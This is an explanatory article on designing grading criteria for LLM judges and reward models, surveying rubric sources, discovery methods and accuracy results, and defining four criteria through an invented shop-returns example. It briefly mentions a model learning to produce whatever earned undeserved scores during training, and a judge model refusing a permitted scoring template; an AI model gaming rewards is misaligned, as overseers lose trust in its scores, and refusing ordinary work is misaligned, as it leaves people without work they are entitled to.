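# Designing evaluation criteria for language models that grade model responses

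## What a grading criterion is and where the usual ones come from

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade text. An engineer gives the judge a prompt, another model's response to it, and an instruction about what to look for, and the judge returns a score. Engineers also show a judge two responses to the same prompt and have it pick the better one.

Where a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a working program, nobody needs a judge. A letter of complaint or a summary of a news story has no answer key. For such texts researchers long relied on measures that count the words a text shares with a reference version by a human writer, and those counts track quality badly. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, compared several measures with human ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order as the human raters and 0 means no relation.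 ROUGE, the standard word-overlap measure, scored between 0.165 and 0.205 depending on the variant, and GPT-4 as a judge scored 0.514. (A smaller model that its developers had trained specifically for evaluation had already reached 0.474, so the judge's own lead was small.)

A reward model also turns a response into a number, but the number feeds back into training. One model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which somebody has marked the better one. The usual method, which carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives the two responses scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, sets the probability that the first one wins at

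$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

and adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the labels. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, a paper on training methods, argue from this that the order of a reward model's scores deserves more trust than their size. An LLM judge can itself serve as the reward model if a training run uses its scores.

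Developers use grades in three ways. First, they rank systems. The benchmark MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores every response from 1 to 10. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cited a mean MT-Bench score of 7.54 to support its claim to have the best open model trained without data from a stronger one. Second, they label preferences to train a reward model. *UltraFeedback* (Cui and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for this, while Wang and colleagues employed about 200 people because nobody had established GPT-4's biases as an annotator. Third, they use grades directly as rewards when training a model, as *Rubrics as Rewards* does for medical and science questions. A mistaken grade does more damage here than on a leaderboard, because the model can learn to produce whatever earned the undeserved score.

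### A judge prompt and its parts

A minimal judge prompt for a shop's customer-service assistant could look like this:

```
You will read a customer's question, the shop's returns
policy and one reply. Grade the reply on one criterion.

Support: how far the policy backs the claims in the reply.
1 = at least one claim contradicts the policy
2 = no claim contradicts the policy, but at least one
    has no basis in it
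3 = the policy backs every claim

Ignore tone, length and layout.

Question: {question}
Policy: {policy}
Reply: {reply}

Answer with a single number: 1, 2 or 3.
```

The first two lines set the task. "Support" is the criterion, a named quality on which the judge grades a response, and a short definition follows it. The numbered lines are anchors, which define what each score means. Anchors can be descriptions, as here, or example responses. A criterion and its anchors make up a rubric. This rubric has one criterion, but most have several. The line about tone keeps related qualities from affecting the score. A program fills in the slots in braces, and the last line specifies an output format that the program can read. G-Eval adds a list of evaluation steps, which the judge model generates from the task and the criterion.

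*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into standards that another teacher could apply. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also takes its definition from educational measurement, and requires both criteria and descriptions of performance at each level. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. Choi and colleagues, for example, call their list of five criteria a rubric, though it doesn't describe levels of performance.

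Anchors can also conflict with the rest of a prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of misaligned models, prints a judge prompt that scores coherence from 0 to 100, with anchors at 0, 50 and 100. The top anchor requires that the response contain no hallucinations (invented content), but a few lines later the prompt allows a completely incorrect response to score 100 as long as it is coherent. This leaves it unclear how to score a coherent response full of invented facts, and two judge models may well score it differently.

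The returns-policy prompt uses pointwise grading, in which the judge sees and scores a single response. In pairwise grading, the judge compares two responses to the same prompt. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of responses. Four responses require four pointwise judgments or six pairwise comparisons, while eight responses require eight or 28. For this reason, Wang and colleagues had their annotators rate each response separately.

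Grading is holistic when the judge gives one overall verdict and analytic when it gives a separate score for each criterion. A prompt can list several criteria and still ask for a holistic grade. The judge prompt in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines four criteria for summaries at some length but then asks for a single letter (A, B, or E for a tie), so nobody can tell how much each criterion counted towards the verdict.

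Separate scores can show differences that a single verdict hides, provided that graders judge each criterion independently. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) includes a machine-written news summary that at one point repeats the word "camera" three times. Expert raters gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency but 5.0 for factual agreement with the article. Crowd workers distinguished much less between the criteria, and their average scores on all four ranged only from 2.8 for fluency to 3.2 for factual agreement.

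Rubrics also differ in scope. A general rubric is meant for any prompt, while a task-specific rubric is meant for one kind of task, such as summarising news. Either can supply a fixed set of criteria, where the same few criteria apply to every prompt in a collection. A per-prompt rubric instead has criteria for one particular prompt.

### One judge, two instruments

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give a compact way to write down what a rubric does. Let $p$ be a prompt, $x$ a response and $r$ a rubric. Then

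$$M_{J,r}(p,x) = J(p,x;r)$$

is the score that judge $J$ gives to response $x$ under rubric $r$. The semicolon separates what varies from case to case (the prompt and the response) from what the designer fixes in advance. The subscripts on $M$ carry the argument. The measuring instrument is the pair of judge and rubric, so one judge with two rubrics is two instruments, and a score of 8 from one of them need not mean the same as a score of 8 from the other.

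Their example is a shop that takes back electronics within 30 days. A fluent reply tells the customer that she has 60 days. Under a rubric that requires the reply to be "helpful, factual, and clear", a judge may give this reply a high score, because most of what it can see in the text is good. The judge could easily rank it above a curt reply that correctly says 30 days. With the same judge model, the "support" rubric above gives the fluent reply a 1 and the curt reply a 3. Roy and colleagues add that such a flaw in a fixed set of criteria affects every prompt the set is used on, across a whole benchmark or training run.

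*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) reports that G-Eval's published prompt describes fluency very differently from the instructions given to SummEval's human raters. When ChatGPT was the judge and was told to write an analysis before scoring, this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with the human ratings. According to the paper, this is likely because ChatGPT followed the criterion in its prompt, which differed from the one the raters had used. Some of what looks like poor judgment in a judge model may therefore come from the model and the human raters using different rubrics.

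Roy and colleagues kept the judge models the same and changed only the criteria, discarding those on which the response that people preferred did not reliably score higher. The judges' accuracy at picking the preferred response rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judge models and two prompt templates. This is a modest gain on a task where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

### Where the names come from

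Most of the familiar criteria come from two lines of research with different aims, one on automatic summaries and the other on making chat assistants behave well.

The summarisation criteria are the older set. Fabbri and colleagues wanted to know which automatic measures agree with people, so they collected human ratings of summaries from 16 systems, on 100 news articles, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They based their description of coherence partly on a quality question from the Document Understanding Conference, an earlier series of shared evaluations. Three years later, Liu and colleagues put the four criteria into prompts for GPT-4. For dialogue, they instead used the four qualities from Topical-Chat, another human-rated collection. Coherence is the only name that appears in both sets.

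Researchers working on assistants started by asking what an assistant should be like. In 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed "helpful, honest, harmless". The next year, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told the people labelling data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to look for helpful, truthful and harmless responses. People used these criteria to compare whole responses. HH-RLHF, the large preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, records which response in each pair was preferred, with no separate scores for individual qualities.

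Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer to label what makes a response helpful, because a model that learns only from winners and losers may pick up an accident of the data, such as favouring long responses. An earlier dataset, Open Assistant, had rated creativity and humour alongside quality. Humour had a slightly negative correlation with quality (−0.10), and HelpSteer left both out. Wang and colleagues described their choice of attributes as "not exhaustive".

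| Set | Source | Date | Criteria | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Fabbri and colleagues | July 2020 | coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | human ratings of news summaries, for testing automatic measures |
| "Helpful, honest, harmless" | Askell and colleagues | December 2021 | helpful, honest, harmless | a working definition of a well-behaved assistant |
| InstructGPT labelling instructions | Ouyang and colleagues | March 2022 | helpful, truthful, harmless | guidance for people comparing responses |
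| G-Eval | Liu and colleagues | March 2023 | SummEval's four; for dialogue: naturalness, coherence, engagingness, groundedness | pointwise scores from an LLM judge |
| MT-Bench judge prompt | Zheng and colleagues | June 2023 | helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | one overall verdict from an LLM judge, for ranking chat systems |
| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | October 2023 | instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 labels for training reward models |
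| HelpSteer | Wang and colleagues | November 2023 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | human scores from 0 to 4, for training an assistant |

### The same sets in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers kept the names, and sometimes the exact sentences. G-Eval's prompt includes the instruction "Please keep this document open while reviewing, and refer to it as needed," which makes sense for a person reading on a screen but not for a language model. The same sentence appears word for word in the baseline prompts of *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026). Similarly, the summary-comparison prompt given to GPT-4 in the 2025 paper on curiosity-driven training contains a statement that annotators "were instructed to penalize" redundant summaries.

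SummEval also remains a benchmark. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, describe a judge that generates no text. It converts the response and each anchor into lists of numbers, measures how closely they match, and returns a probability for every level of the rubric. Paramasivam and Rajkumar work for CobuildX, the company that built the judge, and tested it on SummEval's 6,400 judgments and other collections. RubriX reached an average rank correlation of 0.483 with the human scores. GPT-4 had reached 0.514 in the G-Eval paper three years earlier, and a commercial rival called Jev reached 0.541.

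The fixed sets of criteria are still used to train new judges, but they make up only a small part of the training data for RubriX. The data include HelpSteer, its successor HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback, and the feedback part of HelpSteer3, but Paramasivam and Rajkumar allowed no more than 25 examples for any one criterion from a public source. These sets therefore supply 375 of 34,261 examples, about 1%. Most of the rest comes from collections with hundreds of custom criteria.

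Choi and colleagues rely much more heavily on a fixed set of criteria. They compare two ways of training a model, and for summarisation and chat the comparison depends largely on which model's responses GPT-5 picks. GPT-5 receives each pair of responses in random order and picks a winner on each of five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that wins on the most criteria is the winner for that prompt. HelpSteer uses the same five criteria in the same order but is not in the paper's reference list, so by 2026 the set had apparently become common enough to use without citation.

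Other recent sets of criteria overlap with these but are not identical. The judge rubric in *RPRA* (2026), a paper on predicting a judge's verdict before a model responds, names its criteria after faults: inaccuracy, irrelevance, incompleteness and incoherence. Rao and Callison-Burch built a chatbot test set whose criteria include factual accuracy and helpfulness, as well as satisfaction, naturalness, specificity and response length.

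### Names that recur and meanings that move

Sets of grading criteria use many of the same names, but their definitions are less consistent, so the field may not have settled on a shared handful of qualities. Nearly every set for assistants includes helpfulness, and nearly every set for scoring writing includes coherence. The sets also include some term for getting the facts right, such as accuracy, correctness, truthfulness or consistency.

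Helpfulness can be the whole grade or only part of it. In HelpSteer, it is the overall score, and the other four criteria are meant to explain it. In the MT-Bench prompt, it is one of six factors. Choi and colleagues give it one of five votes, the same weight as verbosity.

In summarisation, relevance means "Selection of important content from the source", the SummEval definition quoted in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), so a summary can fail on relevance even if every sentence stays on topic. In a chat setting, relevance usually means that the response addresses the question, as in the RPRA rubric. Consistency has also changed meaning. Fabbri and colleagues use it for agreement between the summary and the article, while criteria sets for assistants include it in the definition of coherence, where it means that a response does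 not contradict itself. SummEval's coherence is therefore a different measurement from HelpSteer's, because it covers how well the sentences of a summary build on one another rather than how clear and self-consistent a response is.

Ouyang and colleagues deliberately changed "honest" to "truthful". They reasoned that honesty is a match between what a model states and what it believes, and that nobody could observe a model's beliefs, but labellers could at least check whether a statement was true. UltraFeedback uses both words, with "honesty" referring to whether the confidence a response expresses fits its correctness.

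The meaning of verbosity has changed the most. In HelpSteer it is the amount of detail in a response, and a high score is neither good nor bad. Wang and colleagues wanted it for a training method in which a developer requests a level of each attribute and the model writes to match. Its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.26. Choi and colleagues instead ask GPT-5 whether the length suits the question, so a response can now win on verbosity. Complexity kept its HelpSteer meaning, the level of intellectual depth, but it too now decides a vote, and the wording doesn't specify whether the deeper response should win when the question is simple. Under the majority rule, a response that wins on coherence, complexity and verbosity beats a rival that GPT-5 judged more correct and more helpful.

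## Choosing which criteria to include

Most designers start from an existing list of criteria, usually something like helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. They then have to find out what the list omits and which criteria add nothing. The natural order is to identify the decision the grade will inform, list candidate criteria, merge and prune them, and test the remaining set on comparisons that were not used to choose it.

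Suppose the shop wants to know which of its returns assistant's replies can go to customers without a human check. A promise that the policy doesn't back is then an expensive failure, and a dull opening sentence hardly matters. If the shop were instead choosing between two assistants that both follow the policy, tone might matter most.

The first list of criteria can be long: support, completeness, clarity, readability, politeness, length, customer satisfaction. The designer then decides which to merge by checking whether a reply could score high on one and low on another. Support and completeness stay separate because a reply can state one true rule and omit the deadline the customer asked about. Clarity and readability are hard to distinguish, so they become one criterion. The designer drops customer satisfaction because a judge given only the question, the policy and the reply can't observe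 it. If the assistant is always polite, the designer may also drop politeness, because every reply would get the same score.

For the test, the shop needs pairs of replies in which somebody who understands the decision has marked the better one. The question is how often the judge picks the marked reply with these criteria in its prompt, and how often it does so with no criteria at all. Small tests can't separate similar sets. If $a$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

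$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 68%, the 95% margin of error is 1.7 percentage points with 3,000 pairs and 6.5 points with 200. Testing both versions of the criteria on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, but with 200 pairs, a difference of two or three points is still weak evidence that one version is better.

### Where candidates come from

The easiest way to find candidate criteria is to reuse established ones, which also makes new results easier to compare with old ones. But borrowed criteria keep their definitions from other tasks, as HelpSteer's verbosity did.

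A designer can also describe the task to a language model and ask it for criteria. AgentEval, a method that Arabzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, does this and then drops criteria whose scores don't distinguish responses from copies with random sentences deleted. Roy and colleagues ran it on four collections of preference pairs: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and Arena-Expert-5K, which holds expert-level questions from the voting site Chatbot Arena. AgentEval returned helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance all four times, even for HH-RLHF, where users ask for help with crimes and other dangerous acts and one might expect a criterion about harm. These four qualities may fit every task, or the model may have repeated the list most common in its training text. If it was repeating that list, describing the task is only a slower way to arrive at the conventional criteria.

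The third source of criteria is preference data, in which someone has already marked the better response in each pair. A model then works out which qualities explain those choices. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses the choices into a few principles. AutoRule (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts rules from a model's written reasoning about why one response was preferred. CritiQ (Guo et al., 2025), which comes from work on the quality of training data, searches human comparisons for reusable criteria.

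These methods can find criteria that conventional lists miss. For HH-RLHF, CritiQ returned a single criterion, safety, which is the one AgentEval had left out. The methods can also pick up chance features of the sample. For HelpSteer3, a varied collection that includes a lot of programming, Inverse Constitutional AI produced just two criteria, one favouring "more complete narrative resolution" and the other favouring benefits listed in bullet points. One of AutoRule's 33 rules for the same collection concerns the syntax of MongoDB, a database program. On UltraFeedback, CritiQ's nine criteria include helpfulness, correctness, clarity and relevance, which suggests that the conventional names describe something people (or at least labellers) respond to.

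Another way to list candidate criteria is to write them from several points of view. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model write criteria as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. They argue that a single all-purpose evaluator leaves "dimensional blind spots". In their example, a prompt asks for an analysis of the strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A single evaluator wrote criteria such as "lists all NASDAQ-listed companies", and a response that skimmed over Apple and Amazon could pass. The criteria from the five roles together covered whether the response admits that the task is impractical and sets a sensible scope. Fu and colleagues write criteria separately for each prompt, but a designer could use the same five roles to write criteria for a whole task.

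*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) derives criteria from the comments that experts leave in the margins of drafts. A model infers a first set of criteria from the comments, then uses it to predict what the expert wrote about other passages. The model cites the criteria behind each prediction, so a mismatch shows whether to add a missing criterion, split a broad one, or merge two redundant ones. For an organisation with years of marked-up documents and no written standard, these comments may be the most practical source of criteria.

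### From 3,151 candidates to 20

Roy and colleagues describe the most complete procedure for turning preference data into a short list of criteria. It has four stages, and the numbers below are for UltraFeedback.

In the first stage, extraction, DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, reads 1,000 prompts, each with two responses and a note of which one won. For each pair, it names the qualities on which the responses meaningfully differ, describes good performance on each in general terms, and scores both responses. The paper's main text gives 5 to 15 criteria per pair, but the extraction prompt it prints asks for three to five. The total of 3,151 candidate criteria, about three per pair, fits the extraction prompt better.

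Most of these candidates repeat one another in different words. The second stage therefore converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists, and groups similar descriptions into clusters.

Criteria with similar wording can differ in meaning, so in the third stage a language model divides each cluster into groups that it can safely merge. Under the high-and-low test, two criteria may merge only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Accuracy about biology and accuracy about SQL, a database language, sound alike but fail this test, because a model can be accurate about one subject and not the other. The printed prompt sets a looser standard, which is to merge criteria that measure the same "fundamental quality" and keep them separate when in doubt. Each merge combines at most five criteria, which limits how much detail is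 lost. The model then writes a single description for each merged group, and the clustering starts again on the shorter list. The number of criteria fell from 3,151 to 2,239, then 1,212, then 711.

The last stage is selection. Only criteria that stood for at least ten of the original candidates stayed in, which left 40. From these the procedure picks 20 one at a time, by a rule that rewards wide support and penalises similarity to what is already in the set. In its standard form, the rule takes the criterion $c$ with the highest value of

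$$\lambda \cdot \text{support}(c) - (1-\lambda)\max_{c' \in R} \text{similarity}(c, c')$$

where $R$ is the set chosen so far and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. Support here grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates behind a criterion, so a criterion with 200 candidates doesn't crowd out everything else. A further filter removes descriptions that are too generic.

A person still needs to review the output. The printed list for UltraFeedback has 21 entries instead of the stated 20, and two of them are named "follows_specified_structure". One of those two requires exactly three bullet points under every category, a requirement that must have come from particular prompts and is useless for most others.

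Fu and colleagues object to this kind of merging. They delete a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. They argue that a model deciding which criteria are redundant adds its own judgment, which may be biased. They also argue that repetition is informative. If the user and the subject expert both ask for evidence, evidence probably matters, and merging the two requests halves its influence on the total. This concern about weights is fair, but a designer can address it by merging the criteria and explicitly giving the result a larger weight. For a fixed set that people have to read and maintain, a short list with explicit weights seems better than a long one whose weights depend on how often a criterion happens to recur.

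### Separating responses and predicting the winner

The selection rule above favours criteria that often distinguish two responses. Roy and colleagues point out that such a criterion may still not predict which response people prefer. For example, two responses nearly always differ in length, so length is often a candidate, but people prefer the longer response only about half the time.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of responses. Length applies to all of them, and the longer response wins 51. Factual support applies only to the 25 pairs where the prompt asks for facts, and the better-supported response wins 20 of those. Length applies to four times as many pairs but predicts the winner about as well as a coin flip, while factual support is right in 80% of the pairs where it applies.

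The remedy is a second filter. For each of the 40 criteria, a judge scores both responses in the pairs that had served for discovery, and a criterion stays if

$$\frac{\text{pairs in which the preferred response scores higher on } c}{\text{pairs to which } c \text{ applies}} \geq \eta$$

for some threshold $\eta$. The rest are dropped without any attempt to rewrite them. With length, a designer can often do better than drop it. A longer response is good when it adds a detail the reader needs and bad when it pads, so "contains the needed detail" and "repeats nothing" may both predict preference where length itself doesn't.

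This filter raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The gain was about 10.6 points on UltraFeedback and between one and two points on each of the other three collections, so UltraFeedback accounts for roughly 72% of the total. The unfiltered criteria had also done the most harm on UltraFeedback. Judges given those criteria scored between 8.5 and 17.4 points lower than the same judges with no criteria, and the filter mostly undid this damage.

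The likely explanation is in the unfiltered list, where several criteria reward a bare response: the simplest structure, no extra information, no invitation to continue the conversation. Inverse Constitutional AI, using the same collection, found that the preferred response was the one with "a more detailed explanation". A judge that applied the bare-response criteria would often have picked the other response. Roy and colleagues call their input human preference data, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the largest part of the improvement is better agreement with GPT-4's labels.

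### Four criteria, 25 criteria or none

Roy and colleagues also compared their own criteria with those from five other sources. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and the smaller Qwen3-32B. Each judge used two prompt templates. With one, it gave a verdict immediately, and with the other, it first gave a score on every criterion. Roy and colleagues tested the judges on up to 3,000 pairs per collection, none of which had been used in discovery, and took the majority verdict from five runs on each pair. The accuracy figures below are averages over the four collections.

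| Source of criteria | Average number of criteria | Number for UltraFeedback | Share that applies to a typical UltraFeedback prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 4 | 63% | 67.5% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 4 | 82% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 9 | 75% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 20 | 3% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE before the preference filter | 20 | 20 | 58% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE after the preference filter | 20 | 20 | 34% | 68.6% |
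| AutoRule | 26.2 | 25 | 40% | 68.2% |
| No criteria | 0 | 0 | – | 68.7% |

The last row, which uses no criteria, comes from the paper's appendix. It averages five of the six combinations of judge and template. The sixth is left out because DeepSeek-V3 refused the scoring template when there were no criteria to score, so its figure means little. On the same five combinations, no source of criteria did better than the 68.7% reached without any. Auto-Rubric matched that figure, the filtered PReMISE set reached 68.5%, and the other published methods fell between 67.8% and 68.2%.

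Sets of about three to 26 criteria all score between 65% and 69%, and so does an empty set. The scores are even closer on HH-RLHF. Averaged over the judges and templates, CritiQ's single criterion scores 63.0%, AutoRule's 19 rules score 62.7%, and an empty set scores 62.8%.

One explanation is that these judges have already learned what people tend to like. Their training included a great deal of preference data, so a reminder to value accuracy adds nothing. Another is that the judges may largely ignore the list, since the prompt states that not every criterion applies and instructs them to weigh the ones that matter. Auto-Rubric, whose criteria are mostly tied to individual prompts, averages 0.6 applicable criteria per UltraFeedback prompt and still performs as well as the best, so the criteria probably contribute little.

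Results from the two templates support this reading. When the judges had to score every criterion before giving a verdict, the unfiltered PReMISE set did worse on UltraFeedback, by 3.0 to 6.2 points depending on the judge, while the filtered set did slightly better, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. Making a judge attend to its criteria seems to amplify their effect, good or bad. The best result was 85.2%, for Kimi with the filtered set. This is 1.6 points above Kimi with no criteria, and both scores have a margin of 1.3 points.

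When the grade is computed entirely from the criterion scores, the judge can't adjust it, so the choice of criteria should matter more. In Fu and colleagues' method, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the grade is the weighted share of yeses. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 74.8% accuracy with criteria from five roles, compared with 67.8% with the best other way of writing criteria that they tried. Five roles also produce more criteria than one evaluator does, so we can't tell from these two figures alone how much of the gain came from better coverage and how much from a longer list.

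Criteria should also matter more when a judge couldn't guess the standard. Yoshida and colleagues scored how closely a model's comments matched experts' comments, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average over nine tasks was 2.90 with no criteria, 4.66 with the first inferred set and 4.93 after refinement. Some tasks improved a lot, such as cybersecurity, which went from 1.18 to 7.43. But for seven of the nine tasks, the researchers had built the expert comments from an existing rubric, so there was a hidden standard to recover. The other two tasks used comments from ordinary reviewing, and their gains were smaller, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. Predicting a comment is also different from grading a response, though both depend on knowing what the expert cares about.

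This evidence doesn't establish a right number of criteria, but it suggests that using more than a handful adds little when the goal is to predict general preferences, and that an untested set can make a judge worse. The smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did slightly worse with the filtered PReMISE set than with no criteria under both templates. It is better to add a criterion because it covers a failure that could change the decision, or because someone needs its score to see what to fix. Each criterion adds work, since the judge has to score it and people have to keep its wording up to date. A longer list also may not measure more qualities, because several criteria may rise and fall together. The number of independent qualities they measure, called their effective dimensionality, can be well below the number of criteria.

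### What a missing criterion costs

A set of criteria can agree closely with general preferences and still miss what a product is for. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests personalisation, meaning how well a response fits a particular user. Each of its 8,298 cases has a description of an invented person, a question and two responses. Nine people chose the response that suited the invented person better and was more helpful.

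Tao and colleagues tested whether familiar criteria already covered personalisation. They used a reward model that scores responses on HelpSteer2's five criteria, which are the same as HelpSteer's. They pooled all the responses and correlated each criterion's score with whether people had chosen the response. They found "little correlation" and concluded that the five criteria don't capture personalisation.

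That conclusion is too strong given their other results. Within a pair, the response that scored higher on any one of the five criteria was the chosen one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For questions written around a specific person, the figures ranged from 68% for complexity to 70% for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose two responses to an easy question score 3.9 and 3.8, two responses to a hard question score 2.1 and 2.0, and people choose the higher-scoring response each time. The scores match people's choice in both pairs, yet across the four responses the correlation between score and being chosen is only about 0.06, because most of the variation in scores comes from the questions. A pooled correlation can therefore make a criterion look useless when it works well for comparing two responses to the same prompt.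 Designers who test a set of criteria for pairwise use should count how often the higher-scoring response in a pair is the one people chose.

The effect of the missing criterion shows in the difficult cases. In the easy cases, where one response is typically personalised and the other generic, verbosity alone was right 84% of the time on the person-specific questions, probably because tailoring a response tends to make it longer. In the hard cases, where both responses were personalised to some degree and people agreed less about the winner, the five criteria were right between 61% and 65% of the time. GPT-4.1, given the person's description and asked to pick the more personalised response, reached 69.1% on those hard cases and 77.2% on all the person-specific questions. Only part of the gap can be due to the missing criterion, because GPT-4.1 is also a far stronger model than the one that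 produced the five scores.

A designer of a personal assistant could easily overlook this gap, because verbosity, at 84%, looks like a good criterion until both candidate responses are long. The designer can check for it by collecting pairs of responses that differ mainly in the quality the product depends on, then testing whether the current criteria identify the better one.

### When preferences shouldn't decide

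A safety floor is a minimum that a response must meet whatever its other merits. Roy and colleagues state that their method does not cover safety floors or hard policy rules. This limit follows from the method's two filters.

The frequency filter removes any criterion with fewer than ten candidates behind it from 1,000 pairs, so it will probably remove one about a dangerous failure that appears in only five pairs, however serious the failure is. The method's criteria for HH-RLHF, where harmful requests come up constantly, include one about refusing them, but its criteria for UltraFeedback do not.

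The preference filter removes any criterion that raters don't reward. Suppose the shop asks members of the public to compare replies about returns. They don't know the policy, and many will prefer a warm reply that promises 60 days to a curt one that correctly says 30. In those pairs, the rejected reply scores higher on "support". With enough such pairs, the filter drops support, the criterion the shop needs most.

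A criterion should override the rater's preferences when the rater can't see the violation, when the harm would fall on someone else, or when the rater has no authority to waive the rule, as with a legal duty or the shop's own terms. Whoever is responsible for the decision has to add these criteria by hand, and agreement with ordinary preferences is the wrong test for them. The shop can instead write pairs of responses in which the rule determines the better one, such as a pleasant false promise and a blunt true statement, and require the judge to get nearly all of them right. It then makes sense to use the criterion as a gate that a response must pass before its other scores count, so that a pleasant tone can't make up for a false promise.

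Floors also have a drawback, because a judge that misapplies one will reject good replies outright. If the shop made politeness a floor, it would lose correct replies over their tone. Preferences are the better guide when a quality is a matter of degree and the rater is the person it affects.

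## Defining helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and clarity

Two engineers can agree that replies should be helpful and still score the same reply four points apart, because one judges what the reply offers and the other judges what the customer ends up with. Each criterion therefore needs a definition as well as a name. It makes sense to define helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and clarity together, since most disagreements arise over where one ends and another begins.

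An invented case from the shop shows how the criteria differ. Customers can return an item within 30 days of delivery, or 14 days for sale items, by printing a label from their account page and posting the item. The shop also repairs faults for free in the first year, and customers can start a repair at any branch or through an online form. A customer writes that her full-price headphones arrived 40 days ago and one side has gone quiet. She asks whether she can still return them and what she can do if not.

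| Reply | Text | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Relevance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, you can. Returns are open for 60 days after delivery, so you have 20 days left. Print a label from your account page, pack the headphones and post them to us. | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | No. 30 days, 14 for sale items. | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | Returns run from delivery, and sale items have 14 days while others have 30, with labels on the account page, so as day 40 comes after day 30 the headphones can't go back, although for a year the shop repairs faults free, at any branch or through the form, and the 14 days for sale items also run from delivery. | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

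The scores are out of 5 and follow a simple principle, that each fault should cost points on only one criterion. Missing content lowers helpfulness, false content lowers accuracy, surplus content lowers relevance, and poor presentation lowers clarity. Written out as definitions, the four criteria look like this:

| Criterion | What the judge scores | What the judge needs to see | When it doesn't apply |
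|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | how far the response would let the user do what they are trying to do, if every statement in it were true | the prompt and any earlier conversation | the assistant should refuse the request |
| Accuracy | how far the claims in the response agree with a named source | the source, as well as the prompt | the response makes no claim that anyone could check |
| Relevance | how much of the response serves the user's request | the prompt and any earlier conversation | the prompt leaves the subject open |
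| Clarity | how easily the intended reader can follow the response in one reading | a description of the reader | the output is for a program, not a person |

### Helpfulness

Reply A gets 5 for helpfulness because, under the definition, the grader treats a reply's statements as true. If the returns window really were 60 days, the customer would have nothing left to work out. Reply B answers her first question but omits the repair, so it gets 3. Reply C contains everything she needs, but she has to work out that the rule about faults covers her headphones, so it loses a point.

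If helpfulness means actual benefit to the user, A's score drops from 5 to 1, even though the reply and the facts are the same. The user would post the headphones to the shop, which would send them back with one side still quiet.

Either meaning of "helpfulness" is defensible, but the rubric has to specify one. Actual benefit suits a grade with a single criterion, but if accuracy is graded separately, the false promise of 60 days counts twice. Judging helpfulness as if the response were true avoids the double count, but anyone who sees "helpfulness: 5" beside a false promise without the definition will be misled. A designer who publishes the separate scores might do better to call this criterion "completeness".

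Published definitions often leave the choice open. Roy and colleagues list AgentEval criteria for UltraFeedback that define helpfulness as "actionable, comprehensive, and solution-oriented information". Reply A is all three, but the definition doesn't specify whether the false promise matters.

A question based on a false belief is a harder case. Suppose the customer had asked how to use her 60-day right of return. One reply could explain the labels, as she asked, and another could correct her and point her to the repair desk. Roy and colleagues' criteria for HH-RLHF support both replies, because one criterion requires the response to resolve the query "without challenging" its premise, while another requires it to refute misunderstandings in the first sentence. The definition in the table favours the correction, because she is trying to get working headphones.

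Refusals need separate treatment. If a user asks the assistant for another customer's address, the right reply is a refusal, which would score 1 for helpfulness because it gives the user none of what they wanted. It is better to mark helpfulness as not applicable and grade the reply on a safety criterion.

### Accuracy

A judge can't score accuracy without something to compare the response with. The judge model's own knowledge may be enough for a question about the boiling point of water. It doesn't help with the shop question, because a 60-day window is plausible and only the shop's policy shows that it is wrong. Without the policy in its prompt, a judge can give response A full marks every time.

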